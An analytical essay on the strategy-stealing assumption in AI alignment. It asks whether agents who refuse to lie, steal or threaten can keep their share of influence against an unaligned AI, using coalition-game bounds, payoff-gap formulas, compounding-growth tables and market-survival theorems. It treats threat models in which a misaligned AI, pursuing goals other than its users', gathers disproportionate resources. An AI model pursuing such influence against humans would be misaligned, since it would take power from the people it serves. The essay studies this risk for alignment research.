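# Permissible near-substitutes for forbidden strategies and approximate strategy-stealing

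## Strategy-stealing, side constraints and the weakened claim

Strategy-stealing is the idea that agents with good values (people, firms, states or AI systems) can keep their share of influence over the long-run future by doing whatever works for their rivals. The name comes from the theory of games such as noughts and crosses, where both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts. In such a game the second player cannot have a sure way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. The argument depends only on what the first player could do, not on anyone actually taking or observing a strategy.

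Agents who refuse to lie, steal, threaten or attack pose a problem for the strategy-stealing argument. Their rivals may do all four, which gives them winning strategies that these agents cannot use. A weaker version of the argument might still hold if most of those strategies have an honest and peaceful alternative that works nearly as well.

### The assumption

Paul Christiano (2019) applied the idea to artificial intelligence in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose an unaligned AI, one that pursues something other than what its users want, such as making paperclips, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each can expect as much influence as the AI, and the humans together end up with 99% of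 it. Jessica Taylor had already proved a similar result for an idealised class of games in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*.

The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption: for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the distant future, a group of humans of about the same size has a corresponding strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence.

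"Flexible" means that the humans can decide later what to do with the influence. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can plan for that from the first day, but humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, so a plan that commits resources to one purpose now is of little use to them. They need money, territory, technology and political power that they can use for any purpose once they decide. The assumption therefore includes the claim that wherever there is a good plan for making paperclips, there is an equally good plan for keeping one's options open.

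The humans should be able to find a plan as good as the AI's without spying on it, because their own AI systems search for ways to gain influence with the same skill. This is also why Christiano regards failure to align AI as the most important way for the strategy-stealing assumption to fail. If people can build very clever AIs but cannot direct them, then building one is an excellent strategy for anyone who happens to want what such AIs want, but useless for everyone else.

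Gathering resources is the easiest thing to copy. An aligned AI can follow the unaligned AI's plan step by step and change only the bank account that receives the money. Christiano considers this case important because he thinks our actions hardly alter which outcomes are physically attainable in the far future. That depends mostly on facts about distant stars, and settling space a few decades earlier or later makes little difference when astronomical events take millions of millennia. Extinction aside, what people can change is how much influence different preferences have, and controlling resources is one of the main ways to give a preference influence.

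Other routes to influence are harder to copy. An agent can favour partners who share its values. A majority can match a minority that does this, but a small minority that copies a majority will gain less, because it has fewer such partners. A parliament with obscure rules may also allow a manoeuvre that helps one particular set of values and has no equivalent for any other.

Christiano then lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Many involve things that humans need and a machine may not, such as bodies that a plague can kill, minds that a clever argument can manipulate, or a way to coordinate around values that nobody can write down. The eleventh is that people want things besides influence. If an AI with 1% of the resources spends everything on the long-run future, and humans spend only a tenth of their 99%, the ratio is 1 to 9.9, and the AI's expected share rises from 1% to about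 9% (Christiano says 10%). He treats this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics.

Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is "a good enough approximation that we can basically act as if it's true", and he treats the eleven failures as a list of things to worry about. One reviewer praised the analysis but concluded from the same eleven points that the assumption is mostly false, since an unaligned force would have enough tactical advantages to gain disproportionate influence even in close to ideal conditions. Another thought Christiano should have concluded that the assumption is more or less totally false in this context and not worth further time. Both reviewers accept his mechanisms but disagree with him about how large the effects are. He gives few numbers, so his list alone cannot settle the disagreement.

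### Why side constraints break it

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the term "side constraint" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint forbids a kind of act even when the act would best serve the agent's goals. For example, someone trying to minimize thefts might steal once to prevent five other thefts, but someone with a side constraint against stealing would not, even though the five thefts would then happen. Nozick based such constraints on the Kantian principle that people are ends and not merely means, and he left open whether they may be violated to prevent a catastrophe.

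Lying, theft, threats and aggression are the obvious candidates for forbidden acts. A strategy is forbidden if it includes any such act, even if nearly everything else in it is harmless. For example, a plan to win a market with a better product and a loyal workforce is forbidden if it also includes forging a test certificate.

As Christiano words it, the assumption covers every strategy an unaligned AI could use, so a single forbidden strategy with no permissible match refutes it. In the bank account example, the copy differs from the original only in where the money ends up, but the constraint is about how the money is made. If the AI made its fortune by fraud, people who will not commit fraud cannot copy its strategy just by changing the account.

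Christiano addresses the problem briefly in his eleventh point. He writes that people may have preferences about how they acquire resources, and that an agent without such scruples could pull ahead. If the preferences are strong, this probably violates strategy-stealing, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He mostly expects the effect to be small, because he thinks people's short-term preferences will largely be compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he is not confident.

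Later debate has often focused on other issues. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai (2026) argues that the strategy-stealing assumption fails even for agents who judge acts purely by their outcomes, because real contests can destroy value as well as divide it. One reply points out that only one of Christiano's eleven points really involves agents who don't judge acts that way.

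In a July 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, divided what people in the field call the "alignment tax" into two parts. The tax is the disadvantage that comes with making an AI safe or good. The first part is technical, since it may be harder to point an AI at good values than at a crude target that is easy to measure. The second part comes from the content of the values themselves, and his example is deontological constraints, the philosophers' name for rules of Nozick's kind. Better engineering could in principle eliminate the first part but not the second, because a perfectly aligned AI that works for people who refuse to lie will also refuse to lie.

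Carlsmith lists constraints among the ways strategy-stealing can fail. He worries most about "locust-like" values, which prize fast growth and consumption for their own sake. He also mentions strategies that involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny along the way, which only some agents will accept, and the burden of keeping frail human bodies alive. A rival that does not care whether its values drift need not spend resources preventing drift. Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others. An agent that never stops to reflect may outpace one that does, even if skipping reflection is a mistake by its own standards.

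He distinguishes all of these from arms races and similar contests that leave every party worse off. In those contests, everyone has a reason to want an agreement to stop, even if one is hard to reach, but a party that is ahead because it lies has no such reason.

Carlsmith concedes that his argument is somewhat unfair, because whoever argues that strategy-stealing fails gets to choose the rival, and some possible values will surely have an edge over yours. If the rival keeps the same rules you do, the constraints cancel out. This concession seems to merit less weight for lying and theft than for locusts, since nobody has to search the space of possible minds to find liars and thieves. But Carlsmith doesn't estimate how much of a disadvantage refusing to lie or steal would be, so we can't tell whether it would be minor or disastrous.

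### The weakened claim

The size of the loss depends on the best thing that a constrained agent can do instead. Take a forbidden strategy s and write V(s) for what it would win against a given set of rivals. Let p be the best permissible strategy against those same rivals. The payoff gap, ε, is the fraction of the forbidden payoff that p fails to reach:

ε = 1 − V(p) / V(s)

When ε is small, p is a permissible near-substitute for s. Suppose a competitor's design is worth 100 to a firm. The firm could steal the files at no cost, or it could buy a licence for 8 and be left with 92, a gap of 8%. If the competitor refuses to sell and the firm has to spend 60 on a design of its own, the gap is 60%. If a permissible strategy leaves the firm at least as well off as stealing would, perhaps because thieves get caught, there is no gap.

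The gap between a forbidden strategy and its permissible substitute has to be measured in the actual contest, against rivals who still use forbidden means. An honest advertiser might reach 95% of a liar's sales in a market where everyone else is honest, but far less in one where competitors spread lies about his product. If his competitors do lie, only the second figure measures the sales he loses by being honest.

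The weakened claim is that for most forbidden strategies, weighted by payoff rather than counted equally, some permissible strategy achieves at least (1 − ε) of the forbidden strategy's payoff. The hope is that approximate strategy-stealing then follows, meaning that constrained agents keep their share of resources up to a constant factor.

A constant factor is a fixed multiplier that does not get worse as the contest goes on or the stakes rise. If the humans in Christiano's example lose a tenth of their share once, they go from 99% to about 89%, and the factor is 0.9. If they lose a tenth again every decade, there is no constant factor and they end up with almost nothing. Even a one-time loss that is proportionally small for the humans can be a large proportional gain for the AI, whose share in the first case rises from 1% to about 11%. A factor of one thousandth would also be constant,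 so the claim is only interesting if the factor is reasonably close to one.

The weighting matters because forbidden strategies differ enormously in payoff. Suppose there are a hundred small forbidden strategies, each worth 1 unit and each with a permissible version that reaches 98% of the payoff, and one large forbidden strategy worth 900 units with no permissible alternative. Then 99% of the forbidden strategies have a near-substitute, but they account for only a tenth of the total payoff, so the count understates how much the constrained agent loses. A rival who can run all the strategies at once collects 1,000 units, while the constrained agent collects 98. If each can run only one strategy, the gap is proportionally larger, with the rival getting 900 units and the constrained agent 0.98.

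If instead the large strategy has an alternative worth 95% as much and the hundred small ones have none, the constrained agent fails to match almost every strategy on the list but still collects 855 of the 1,000 units. If each side can run only one strategy, it collects 855 out of 900.

Many examples of honest businesses doing as well as crooked ones are weak evidence for the claim if they leave out the few acts that could decide the whole contest. A surprise attack that disarms everyone else might be such an act. Another candidate, from Christiano's own list, is a minority with 1% of the world threatening to destroy everything unless it gets half.

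People often cite strategy-stealing as though it had been proved, a complaint made in one of the replies to Wei Dai. Christiano himself writes that there is no clean argument for it. Taylor's theorem concerns exact copying, in which parts of the majority play the same strategy as the minority, and it has no version for approximate copies.

Evan Hubinger's *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020) comes closest to a formal treatment of the approximate case. Hubinger measures how good an AI system is at achieving a given goal by ranking all possible actions by how well they serve it, then finding the top fraction q from which a random pick does as well as the system. The system's optimisation power is −log₂ q, so a system that matches a random pick from the best 1/1,024 of actions has 10 bits. A way of training AI counts as compatible with strategy-stealing if this number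 varies little across the goals that people might want to give the AI. Hubinger's concern is an AI that serves the head of Google faithfully but is much better at making the company money than at leaving the world in a good state, so that all the resources end up going towards the easily measured goal.

Hubinger's test is a definition rather than a theorem, and it doesn't measure the disadvantage that side constraints create. An AI that refuses to lie, whatever its goal, may lose about the same number of bits on each goal. The variation between goals is then small, so the system passes the test, but it still loses to a competitor that lies.

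None of these works proves the near-substitute claim or even states it as a theorem, so it remains a conjecture. The nearest thing to an argument for it in them is Christiano's remark that scruples will mostly be compatible with defence and gathering resources.

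## What the copying theorem guarantees when the copy is imperfect

Taylor's theorem about exact copies has a short proof, and a small change to that proof gives a bound on how much a majority can lose when its copies are imperfect.

### Exact copies

Taylor's theorem concerns a game in which n players each pick an action from the same list and then receive a share of a prize. Shares are never negative and always add up to one, so the game is called unit-sum. They may depend on an unknown fact about the world, X. In an example from Taylor's earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user’s behalf*, the unknown fact is whether the sun will turn green or blue in ten years, and people have to decide now which colour of light their solar panels should absorb.

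The game is symmetric, meaning that a player's share depends on the players' actions, not their identities. If two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Players can form coalitions, and a coalition's policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing its members' actions.

If a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than one, and knows the other players' policy, then by Taylor's Theorem 2 it can get at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever X is. With k = 100, for example, 99% of the players can get at least an expected 99% of the prize.

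To prove this, treat everyone outside the majority as one small coalition with policy π. The small coalition has at most 1/k of the players, so the majority can form k − 1 groups of the same size. Any players left over can do whatever they like. Each group then follows π, making its own random choices. There are now k groups with the same policy, namely the small coalition and its k − 1 copies. Swapping any copy with the original changes nothing about the game, so by symmetry all k groups have the same expected share, s. The shares can't add up to more than one:

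k × s ≤ 1, so s ≤ 1/k

The small coalition therefore gets at most 1/k of the prize, and the majority gets the rest.

The groups need to know the small coalition's policy but not its actual moves. If the policy involves random choices, each group can make its own. The groups also don't need to share any secrets. Taylor mentions this because a small coalition could probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a plan that depended on 99% of the players keeping a secret would be fragile.

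A minority has no comparable guarantee. Taylor's Theorem 1 shows this with a guessing game in which everyone names a number and those who named the most popular one split the prize. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 1,000, and a coalition of 51 of the 100 players secretly agrees on one at random. An outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the same number, so the 49 outsiders together can expect less than 0.1% of the prize. Even if they know the majority's policy exactly, copying it doesn't help, because there are too few of them to make their own number the most popular.

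*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a smaller game of this kind. Three players each vote 0 or 1. If the vote is unanimous, nobody gains or loses. Otherwise the two who agree get half a point each and the third loses a point. If two players always cast the same vote and the third can't predict it, the third loses half a point per round on average, however he votes.

The majority's advantage in these games comes from coordination. Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker*, study one player against a coalition of all the others. They treat full and partial communication within the coalition as separate cases, each with its own game value. In Taylor's guessing game, a majority that couldn't agree privately on a number would have to pick a predictable one or scatter its votes.

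Constrained agents who control less than half of the resources therefore get no protection from Taylor's theorem, however good their permissible strategies are.

### Copies that fall short

The next step is an extension of Taylor's proof and not part of her post. Suppose the small coalition's policy includes theft and the majority refuses to steal. Each of the majority's k − 1 groups uses a permissible substitute instead, which earns at least (1 − ε) of what the small coalition earns. If the small coalition's share is s, each group gets at least (1 − ε)s, and the total still can't exceed one:

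s + (k − 1)(1 − ε)s ≤ 1

s ≤ 1 / (1 + (k − 1)(1 − ε))

The table shows the largest share the small coalition can end up with.

| Payoff gap (ε) | Rival has 1% of players (k = 100) | Rival has 10% (k = 10) | Rival has 50% (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.11% | 11.0% | 52.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.98% | 18.2% | 66.7% |
| 0.9 | 9.2% | 52.6% | 90.9% |

The result is simpler when stated as odds, the constrained agents' share divided by everyone else's share. With exact copies the majority's odds are at least k − 1, and with imperfect copies they are at least (k − 1)(1 − ε). A gap of 10% therefore reduces the majority's guaranteed odds by at most a tenth. This meets the constant-factor requirement of approximate strategy-stealing for a single contest, but not for one in which a shortfall slows growth year after year.

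A large majority can tolerate a very large gap. A majority that starts with 99% of the players keeps at least half the prize as long as each of its groups earns at least 1/99 of what the rival earns. If the two sides start out equal, any gap removes the guarantee of half. The 9.2% in the table comes from the same arithmetic as the case in *The strategy-stealing assumption* where humans spend only a tenth of their resources on the long-run future.

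In Taylor's proof, a copy earns as much as the original because of symmetry. The new inequality doesn't use symmetry. A permissible substitute is a different policy, so symmetry gives no reason to expect it to earn 99% as much as the original, or even 1%. The inequality converts a known gap into a share of the prize, and the only difficulty is finding the size of the gap.

### Players left over

Stuart Armstrong showed that 60% of the players can't always secure 60% of the prize, and a commenter suggested a simpler version of his example. Five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays 1, and those who chose the less popular colour split the money equally. The game is symmetric and zero-sum.

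Suppose two players agree that one will choose red and the other blue. If the other three all choose blue, the four blue players pay 1 each to the single red player, and the pair gains 3 overall. If two of the three choose blue and one chooses red, the three blue players pay 1 each and the two red players get 1.5 each, so the pair gains 0.5 overall. The same happens with the colours reversed. The other three lose as a group whatever they choose, even if they see the pair's choices first.

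Copying works for two of the three players, who can choose one colour each and do exactly as well as the pair. The third player loses 1 because whichever colour he picks becomes the more popular one, and each of the two pairs gains 0.5.

Adding 1 to every payoff and dividing by five turns this into a unit-sum game in which the three players get half the prize. Theorem 2 guarantees them exactly that, since three fifths is between 1/2 and 2/3 and the theorem therefore applies with k = 2. Armstrong's larger versions of the game show that even a coalition with just under two thirds of the players may be unable to get more than half, so Taylor's guarantee can't be improved for symmetric games in general.

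The same rounding affects the approximate bound, because k is the number of whole groups of the rival's size that fit into the total. If the rival has 34% of the players, only two such groups fit, so with a gap of 10% it could end up with as much as 52.6%, the same limit as for a rival with half the players. The rounding hardly matters for small rivals. If the rival has 1.5% of the players, 66 groups fit, and with exact copies it gets at most 1.52%.

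### Measuring the gap

The two shares in the inequality, s and (1 − ε)s, come from the same contest, so the gap in the bound must be measured against a rival who is using the forbidden strategy. An invented game shows how much this matters. Two traders divide a prize of 100, and the table gives what the trader named on the left receives.

| | Against open trade | Against guarded trade | Against theft |
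|---|---|---|---|
| Open trade | 50 | 52 | 10 |
| Guarded trade | 48 | 50 | 45 |
| Theft | 90 | 55 | 50 |

Among honest traders, open trade is better than guarded trade because guards cost money and there is nothing to guard against. Against a thief, the open trader gets 10 to the thief's 90, or 89% less, while the guarded trader gets 45 to the thief's 55, or 18% less. Someone who chose a permissible strategy by studying an honest market would therefore choose open trade, which is the wrong choice against a thief.

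Comparing a market where everyone is honest with one where everyone is crooked also can't show whether honesty puts a trader at a disadvantage. In a symmetric game with a fixed total, players who all use the same strategy have equal expected shares, so two open traders get 50 each, and so do two thieves. The comparison would give a gap of zero for any strategy.

Another way to measure the gap is to ask what an honest trader would gain by turning thief, and this gives a slightly different answer. The guarded trader who faces a thief gets 45 and would get 50 if he stole too, so he gets 10% less by refusing. But a second thief would change the contest, so the bound has to use the 18% gap between the two traders' actual winnings. That limits the thief to 55, exactly what he gets in the table. A 10% gap would give a limit of 52.6, which is too low. In a contest among a hundred groups, one more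 thief will usually matter much less, so the two measures should nearly agree.

Ge and colleagues found a similar mistake in computer players that had practised only against copies of themselves. In their game, 30 players choose A, B or C. If more than 20% choose A, then B beats A and A beats C. Otherwise, C beats B and B beats A. The computer players settled on C, which is a reasonable choice if everyone else does the same. But when the researchers matched them against opponents who chose A about 40% of the time and B about 60%, playing C lost 12.67 points per game on average, where an equal share is zero. An algorithm that learned from the opponents' actual behaviour settled on B and gained one point.

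The gap also depends on how many groups use the substitute at once. When 99 groups copy a rival exactly, any crowding hurts the rival as much as it hurts them, but a substitute can become crowded without hurting the rival. For example, one firm that refuses to bribe officials at home might do well by selling abroad. If 99 firms try this, there may not be enough foreign buyers, while the firm that pays bribes carries on as before.

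The unknown fact X can also lead us to underestimate the gap. In Taylor's solar panel example, if 60% of the panels that people buy absorb green light, a cautious buyer can spend 60% of his budget on green panels and 40% on blue. He then produces the same percentage of the world's energy whether the sun turns green or blue. Taylor's guarantee holds for every value of X because anyone who copies a policy also copies its bets on X.

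Suppose that all blue panels use a stolen design and 99 honest groups refuse to buy them. Each honest group spends its whole budget of 100 on green panels, while one rival with the same budget spends 60 on green and 40 on blue. The rival gets 0.6% of the energy if the sun turns green and all of it if the sun turns blue. With a 60% chance of green, each honest group can expect 60 units of energy and the rival only 52, but the rival's expected share of the total is about 40%. The average amount of energy is misleading here because the honest groups do well only when energy is plentiful. Applying the bound requires calculating the gap in shares of the total, preferably for each possible value of X separately.

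### Position, destruction and knowledge

Real contests are not symmetric, and Taylor saw this as a problem for her theorem. The best way for an agent to gain resources depends on its circumstances, such as its location. A mining company that owns land over a copper deposit should dig there, but its competitors can't copy that by digging on their own land. Taylor suggests treating an action as a way of turning one's circumstances into a plan. The competitors could then copy how the company chooses where to dig. She adds that it is not obvious how to describe another agent's policy in this form, and leaves the question open.

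Ge and colleagues note that assigning positions at random before a game starts makes any game symmetric. This describes poker fairly well, since players change seats and play many hands. It is less helpful for agents who get one position and keep it. Every company had the same prospects before anyone knew who would own the copper, but that doesn't help the companies that ended up without any. Differences in position therefore add to the gap even when neither side breaks any rules.

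The assumption that shares add up to one excludes contests that destroy part of the prize. If a war destroys half the prize, the limit on the rival's winnings still holds as a fraction of the original prize, provided the gap is no larger than ε. But the majority is no longer guaranteed the rest of the original prize. If 99 groups copy exactly, the majority might end up with 99% of what survives, which is 49.5% of the original. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Wei Dai's game in which a player can press a button that may leave both sides with nothing.

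The majority must also know the rival's policy, or rely on its own AI systems to find one that works nearly as well. In a comment on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai objects that knowing what a rival is gaining doesn't always tell you how to gain it yourself. A person playing chess against a superhuman AI may see that it keeps getting better positions, but can't do the same without handing every decision to an AI of his own.

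Even a majority that knows what to do may be unable to organise itself into suitable groups. Christiano worries that unaligned AIs with explicit goals might form one very efficient coalition, while humans who want to keep their options open fail to form the 99 others. He suggests that people could pool their resources and divide the proceeds fairly, or hold lotteries that concentrate influence in fewer hands. He doesn't expect forming these groups to be a large problem.

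In a contest with many rounds, players can learn a policy by watching others use it. Ge and colleagues analyse a player who repeats what one opponent did in the previous round. They assume that all the opponents use the same policy within a round, though it may change from one round to the next. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the copier falls short of an equal share by at most (V + 1)/T per round on average, where T is the number of rounds and V measures how much the payoffs to the copier's possible actions shift in total as the opponents change their policy. Over 1,000 rounds with V = 9, the shortfall is at most 0.01 per round. They prove that no learning method can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than V/T. When a single round decides the contest, the formula guarantees nothing, because there is no earlier move to copy.

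## One-time losses and losses that compound

The bound from the last section, (k − 1)(1 − ε), applies to a single contest. Agents who refuse to steal or lie usually face a long series of contests, and they enter each one with what they won in the last. The long-run effect of a small shortfall depends mostly on whether it lowers their odds once or again in every period.

### Two formulas

Write O for the constrained agents' odds against everyone else. A one-time loss λ changes the odds to

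O × (1 − λ)

and if both sides then grow at the same rate, the odds stay there.

Now suppose that the rivals' resources grow at a rate g and the constrained agents' resources at only g − δ. After t years the rivals have e^(gt) times what they started with, and the constrained agents have e^((g − δ)t) times what they started with. Dividing one by the other cancels g, so the odds are

O × e^(−δt)

To turn odds back into a share, divide O by 1 + O.

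A majority with 99% of the resources has odds of 99 to 1. A one-time loss of 10% of its resources lowers the odds to 89.1 to 1 and the share to 98.9%. A growth deficit of one percentage point a year takes about ten and a half years to lower the odds as much, but the odds then keep falling. The majority's share is 97.3% after 100 years, about half after 460 years and 0.45% after 1,000 years. Anyone who watched only the share would notice the problem late, because in the first century the odds fall by 63% while the share falls by less than two percentage points.

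If the deficit changes from year to year, the odds after T years are O × e^(−(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T)), so the constrained agents keep their share up to a constant factor only if the total deficit over all time is finite. The deficit is negative in years when they outgrow their rivals.

If the deficit starts at 1% and halves every year, the deficits add up to 2% and the odds never fall by more than that. If it is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and the constrained agents eventually lose almost everything, although after a million years the odds have fallen by only 13%.

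The payoff gap ε enters these formulas in two ways. If a single contest divides all the resources, the gap is a one-time loss, and λ is at most ε. If the gap affects yearly income, it slows growth. Suppose the rivals earn 5% a year and reinvest all of it, while the constrained agents earn 10% less using permissible substitutes. The constrained agents then grow 10% more slowly, at 4.5% a year instead of 5%. If forbidden methods help with only a tenth of the rivals' income, the same gap makes the constrained agents grow 1% more slowly.

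### Measuring time by growth

Nobody knows how fast resources will grow in the far future or for how many years, but we can calculate the effect of a proportionally lower growth rate from total growth alone. Suppose the rivals' resources multiply by G before growth ends, and the constrained agents' growth rate is lower by a fraction f. The constrained agents' resources multiply by G^(1−f), so their odds multiply by G^(−f). The table shows this factor for three amounts of total growth.

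| Growth slower by | Resources multiply by 1,000 | By 10^12 | By 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 10^−15 |

Growing by a factor of 10^30 takes about 100 doublings. Agents who grow 1% more slowly miss one of these doublings, which halves their odds, so a majority that starts with 99% ends with 98%. Agents who grow 10% more slowly miss ten, which divides their odds by about 1,000 and leaves the same majority with 9%.

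A payoff gap of 10% can therefore be trivial or disastrous. In a single division of resources, the majority loses a tenth of a percentage point. If the gap applies to all reinvested income until resources have grown by a factor of 10^30, the majority loses nine tenths of all resources.

The speed of growth matters when the deficit is a fixed number of percentage points. If the rivals grow at 3% a year, they need about 2,300 years to multiply their resources by 10^30. A one-point deficit slows the constrained agents' growth by a third and cuts their odds by a factor of 10 billion. If the rivals grow at 30% a year, they need only 230 years, and the same deficit cuts the odds by a factor of ten.

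### When growth ends

A compounding loss is bounded if growth ends at some date, because the deficits after that date are zero and the sum is finite. Growth might end because agents have claimed every resource within reach, which fits Christiano's view that the attainable outcomes depend mostly on distant stars. It might also end earlier, if all parties sign an enforceable treaty that divides the unclaimed resources.

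The treaty or the physical limit must also stop the parties from taking each other's resources. If one side can still seize a little from the other each year, the odds keep falling after growth ends. Contests in which a small advantage is enough to win everything don't follow these formulas.

A loss that continues after growth ends reduces how much the constrained agents can enjoy without reducing how much they own. If they devote 2% of their resources each year to preventing accidents, they can use the other 98% for everything else for as long as the resources last.

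### Sorting constraints

Refusing to seize something usually causes a one-time loss. Suppose a rival takes an undefended island that adds a tenth to its holdings, while the constrained agents leave such islands alone. The constrained agents' odds fall by about 9%, then stay at that level if the island earns the same return as everything else.

Even a long series of seizures can add up to a finite loss. Say the rival seizes land every year worth 1% of what it owned at the start, while all existing holdings grow at 3% a year. Each seizure is a smaller share of the rival's holdings than the last, and the constrained agents' odds never fall by more than a quarter in total. But if the rival seizes land worth 1% of its current holdings every year, their odds keep falling toward zero.

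A one-time loss compounds when the lost resource is productive enough to change the growth rate. Losing ordinary capital doesn't have this effect. Although an agent that has 10% less capital and earns the same return falls further behind in absolute terms, its odds stay constant after the initial loss. But if the island has a mineral that raises the return on all the rival's other holdings from 4% to 4.5%, the constrained agents' odds fall by 39% over a century.

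The same thing can happen if the island grows faster than everything else. If it is worth only 1% of the rival's holdings but grows at 6% a year while everything else grows at 4%, the odds are 7% lower after 100 years, half as high after 230 and a hundredth as high after 460. This requires the rival to keep reinvesting the island's income at 6%, which is unlikely for a mine but more plausible for a technology.

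The effect of a permanent safety cost depends on where the money comes from. A company that spends a tenth of its income on testing, and would otherwise reinvest that money, grows 10% more slowly for as long as it pays. If the money would otherwise go to dividends, the company grows as fast as before and the owners are poorer. A fixed cost, such as one laboratory that can serve a company of any size, becomes negligible as the company grows, so the deficits it causes add up to a finite total.

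Refusing to exploit workers lowers profits every year, so the loss compounds for as long as profits pay for growth. However, the extra wages go to the workers, and if they save as much as their employer would have and share his values, the money stays on the constrained side. The growth deficit also ends if machines take over the work. A deficit of two percentage points a year that lasts 30 years and then disappears causes a one-time 45% reduction in the odds.

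### Who survives in a market

Economists have proved theorems about who ends up with the wealth when small differences between traders last forever. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces the question to a defence of the assumption that firms and investors are rational. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued in the 1950s that it hardly matters if some aren't, since competition will eliminate them. Alchian added that survivors only need to do better than their actual competitors, not as well as possible, which is why a constraint puts no one at a disadvantage among rivals who all share it.

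In 1992 Blume and Easley studied traders who follow fixed rules for saving and investing. According to Sandroni's summary in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), if all the traders save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's outcome eventually hold all the wealth. If no trader follows that rule, the winners are not necessarily the best forecasters.

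The logarithm appears because gains and losses multiply over time. Suppose a thief gains 4% on an honest trader in most years, but each year has a 1 in 20 chance of being caught and losing 60% of his wealth. On average he gains 0.8% a year on the honest trader, but the expected logarithm of his relative wealth falls by about 0.009 a year, so in the long run he almost certainly ends up far behind. In a repeated contest, the payoff gap between theft and honest trade should therefore be the difference in expected logarithmic growth, not in average winnings. Many thieves who pool their winnings could get close to the average, because they are unlikely to all be caught in the same year.

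*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) gives a simple example with two possible events and traders who disagree about the probabilities. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once per period. Each trader consumes a fixed fraction of their wealth and spends the rest on tickets that pay out on heads or tails, in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. Ann thinks heads has a 50% chance, and Bob thinks 60%.

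Bob's wealth relative to Ann's is multiplied by 1.2 (60/50) after heads and by 0.8 (40/50) after tails. One head and one tail leave this ratio at 96% of its earlier value, so it falls by about 2% per toss on average. If both save at the same rate, this continues until Ann owns nearly everything. The price of a ticket is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so it moves towards the correct 50%.

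The general result uses what Blume and Easley call a survival index:

survival index = log β − I

Here β is the trader's discount factor, which measures patience. In the coin example, β is also the fraction of wealth that the trader invests each period. I is the relative entropy of his beliefs, which measures how far they are from the truth. It is zero for Ann and about 0.02 for Bob. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning his consumption goes to zero with probability one. Having the highest index does not always guarantee survival, since traders who tie for it may fare differently. For traders like Ann and Bob, the difference between their indices is the growth-rate deficit δ.

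Sandroni proved a similar result for an economy whose assets yield uncertain income. If all traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, where nobody can gain without someone else losing, survival depends only on traders' discount factors and beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk. This result covers economies with complete markets, where traders can insure against or bet on every possible event.

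These theorems assume that the economy's total resources stay below some fixed limit. Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may fail if the limit rises too quickly, which matters for any argument about a long period of growth. But Borovička (2013), *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, reviews later work in which this problem does not arise for the standard models. In those models, only the traders with the most accurate beliefs survive, however the economy grows, as long as all traders have the same preferences and bounded relative risk aversion.

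None of these models includes side constraints. But if refusing to steal lowers a trader's log growth by δ each period and changes nothing else, we can subtract δ from his index just as we subtract I. Even a tiny δ eventually eliminates him unless something offsets it. The theorems describe the limit as time goes to infinity, however, and he may keep nearly all his wealth for centuries.

### Saving more

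Patience, for example, can compensate for mistaken beliefs. Suppose Ann invests 95% of her wealth each period and Bob invests 98%. Her index is about −0.051 and his is about −0.041, so Bob's wealth grows about 1% per toss relative to Ann's. Her share of total wealth shrinks toward zero even though her beliefs are correct, and ticket prices settle at Bob's mistaken probability of 60%.

A constrained trader could use the same method. If his rival consumes 5% of its wealth each year and invests 95%, and his own investments return 1% less, he has to invest 0.95/0.99, or about 96%, of his wealth to keep up. He then consumes about 4% instead of 5%, a cut of about a fifth. If his investments return 5% less, he can keep up only by consuming nothing, and with any larger handicap no amount of saving is enough.

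How much saving can help therefore depends on how much the rival consumes. If the rival reinvests everything, as an AI that only wants paperclips might do for a very long time, nobody else can save a larger share. People also need food and housing while they wait, though they may find it easier to postpone their other consumption for a limited period, such as the settlement of space, than forever.

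Firms face a version of the same choice, because the decision rules that maximise a firm's expected profits differ from the ones that give it the best chance of surviving. Blume and Easley describe a result by Dutta and Radner about firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay their owners. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain amount of its earnings, so a long enough run of losses can bankrupt it.

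When markets are incomplete, saving decisions can eliminate the traders with correct beliefs. Suppose some traders are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. A rational trader sees that the asset is now a poor investment, so she consumes more today. Saving less is the best choice by her own standards, but it drives her out of the market.

### When handicapped traders survive

In the index, a trader's handicap is the same whatever his share of the market, but in some economies it changes with that share. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, studied two groups of traders who disagree about how fast the economy grows. He found that, for a wide range of plausible preferences, the less accurate group can coexist with the more accurate one forever or take over.

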